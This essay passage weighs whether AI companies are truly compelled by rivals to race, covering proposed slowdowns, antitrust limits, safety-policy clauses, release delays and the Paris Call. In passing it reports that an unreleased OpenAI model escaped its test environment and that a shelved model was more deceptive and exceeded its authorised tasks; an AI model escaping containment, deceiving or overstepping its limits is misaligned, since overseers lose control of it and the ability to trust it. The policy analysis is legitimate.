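The heads of several AI companies have said that their companies are moving too fast, and most of them want to slow down together. In his September essay, Amodei warned of a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" and proposed three steps. The first is for Anthropic alone to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. The second, common limits on the rate of progress, would need the cooperation of other companies in democratic countries. The third, a global agreement, would need the cooperation of authoritarian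 governments as well. He argued that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work without sacrificing their commercial advantage, which implies that slowing down alone would sacrifice some of it.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed with him within hours. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman had already talked to his staff about a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals. In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed a standards body that would test leading models and might eventually coordinate a slowdown, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*.

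Antitrust law might prevent AI companies from agreeing to slow down, even if they were willing, because a promise among competitors to hold back a product can look like a cartel, whatever its purpose. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* mentions that Altman asked Congress whether an industry-wide slowdown would break antitrust law, which the Justice Department also used to sue RealPage.

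Companies' safety policies also take rivals into account. Under the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI adopted in April 2025, the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, and it must announce the adjustment. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that promise with a policy that separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

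These clauses come close to a positive result on the rivals test, because they make a company's caution depend on what its rivals do, even if its beliefs about AI stay the same. They are also somewhat better evidence than speeches, since a company that weakens a public promise can expect criticism. But a clause that lets a company relax its safeguards doesn't show that competition has ever made it do so, and a company that never meant to pause would also want such a clause.

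Anthropic also creates some of the pressure it describes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) accepts that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks this is worth it because a leading company can get others to copy its safety practices, partly by hiring people who care about them. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic's racing leads others to race and that its safety practices are still far from adequate. As in the bidding game, each company considers the harm its rivals do to it more readily than the harm it does to them.

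### Delays that companies have accepted

Some companies have slowed down without an agreement. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment. In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

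OpenAI said in November that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that suspending training and evaluation in September had put the company at a real competitive disadvantage. If so, competition from strong rivals did not force OpenAI to release whatever it had built. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, however, so the delay was fairly short.

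A company can withhold a model from customers and still use it for research. Anthropic hadn't released the models behind its acceleration. A company could publicly delay a model's release for six months while the model worked on its successor every day.

Under its latest commitment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the delay could grow over time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the promise hopelessly small. He supposes that AI might become dangerously capable within six more generations of Claude, in which case six 14-day waits would add only 84 days.

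Even 84 days may overstate the effect, because the company can keep using the previous model during the wait. METR identified three internal Anthropic models that finished training between July and October, or roughly one every six weeks. If the current model makes research 1.9 times as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one would make it 2.1 times as fast, a 14-day wait keeps the company at the lower speed for two weeks out of six. The average is then 2.03, so research slows by about 3 per cent. Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model by at least six weeks probably slows its research more.

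Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much more capable model to develop its successor, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. The gap between this and 14 days roughly indicates how much competition keeps Anthropic from waiting longer, since it will apparently accept a longer delay if its rivals have to accept it too. But proposing such a law is much easier than obeying it, and the longer wait would apply only to large jumps in capability.

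### The Paris Call and other common rules

On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to have outside testing "where appropriate", The Next Web reported. They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

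The Paris Call is almost useless as a test of who would accept a common ban. It doesn't restrict how much research a company may hand to its models, so a company that wanted to automate all of its research could sign it. Refusals to sign are also hard to interpret. Google stayed out although Hassabis had publicly supported a much stronger form of coordination, so its absence can't simply mean that everyone there wants to race. Meta and the American government may have objected to the text, the forum or any common rule.

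OpenAI and Anthropic both published proposals for limiting AI development on 30 November. OpenAI wants AI companies to agree on thresholds for how far AI may surpass people, and to require proof of adequate safeguards before anyone crosses one. It argues that without shared standards, a lab that slows down can't know whether others are doing the same. Diario TI points out that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants legislation that would let public agencies or licensed outsiders block the training or release of a model.

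Both companies therefore favour a limit over a ban, and Amodei calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable. A survey about a complete ban alone would miss any wish they have to automate research more slowly, as it would with firms in the AI layoff trap.

A limit on such research would be difficult to check. The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI's speed?* observes that a data centre training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. It contrasts this with the 1963 test ban treaty, which covered nuclear tests in the atmosphere but not underground, because other countries couldn't detect underground tests from a distance. Outside evaluators with access to staff and records could see more, and METR's work at Anthropic shows that a company can allow this. However, Anthropic decided what to remove from the findings before they were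 published.

### Why a claim of compulsion is weak evidence

A company that says its rivals leave it no choice may be right, but it also has a reason to say so when it's wrong, because the claim excuses conduct that people would otherwise blame it for. If a company that has no choice would make the claim 90 per cent of the time, and a company that simply wants to win would make it 70 per cent of the time, hearing the claim should raise a listener's estimate that the company has no choice from 50 per cent to only 56 per cent.

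Similarly, a company gives up little by promising to slow down if everyone else does, because it never has to act on the promise while the others keep going. The New Indian Express describes a model of a race between two rivals in which, under some conditions, both would prefer to pause but fear that the other will cheat, and under others, both want to race. Executives' speeches don't show which case applies, since they could give the same speeches in both.

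The companies may also benefit from calling for restraint, though this does not make their warnings insincere. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. A common limit could help preserve its lead. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and an analyst in TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* said that its reputation for safety is part of what investors are being asked to pay for.

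Olsaretti's definition would also require that these companies lack an acceptable alternative, which is doubtful. A company with a target valuation of $2 trillion could lose a lot of business and survive. Altman postponed OpenAI's own share sale in September because of safety concerns and told Fortune that "we don't feel pressure on that". A smaller developer that would run out of money if it fell six months behind could more convincingly claim that it was compelled.

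Amodei continues mainly because he believes that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first if careful companies stopped. If he is right, he has a strong reason to continue, but he is still making a choice, like the doctor who defers to a better machine for her patients' sake. His reason does little to justify letting models run the research, because a lead over another country is of little use to people who can't control what they have built.

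Actions a company takes against its commercial interest are better evidence than its statements. OpenAI's suspended training and Anthropic's six-week delay suggest that these companies have some freedom to slow down and some willingness to use it. A more revealing test would be whether a company still keeps its models out of research after a rival has stopped doing so and begun to take its customers.
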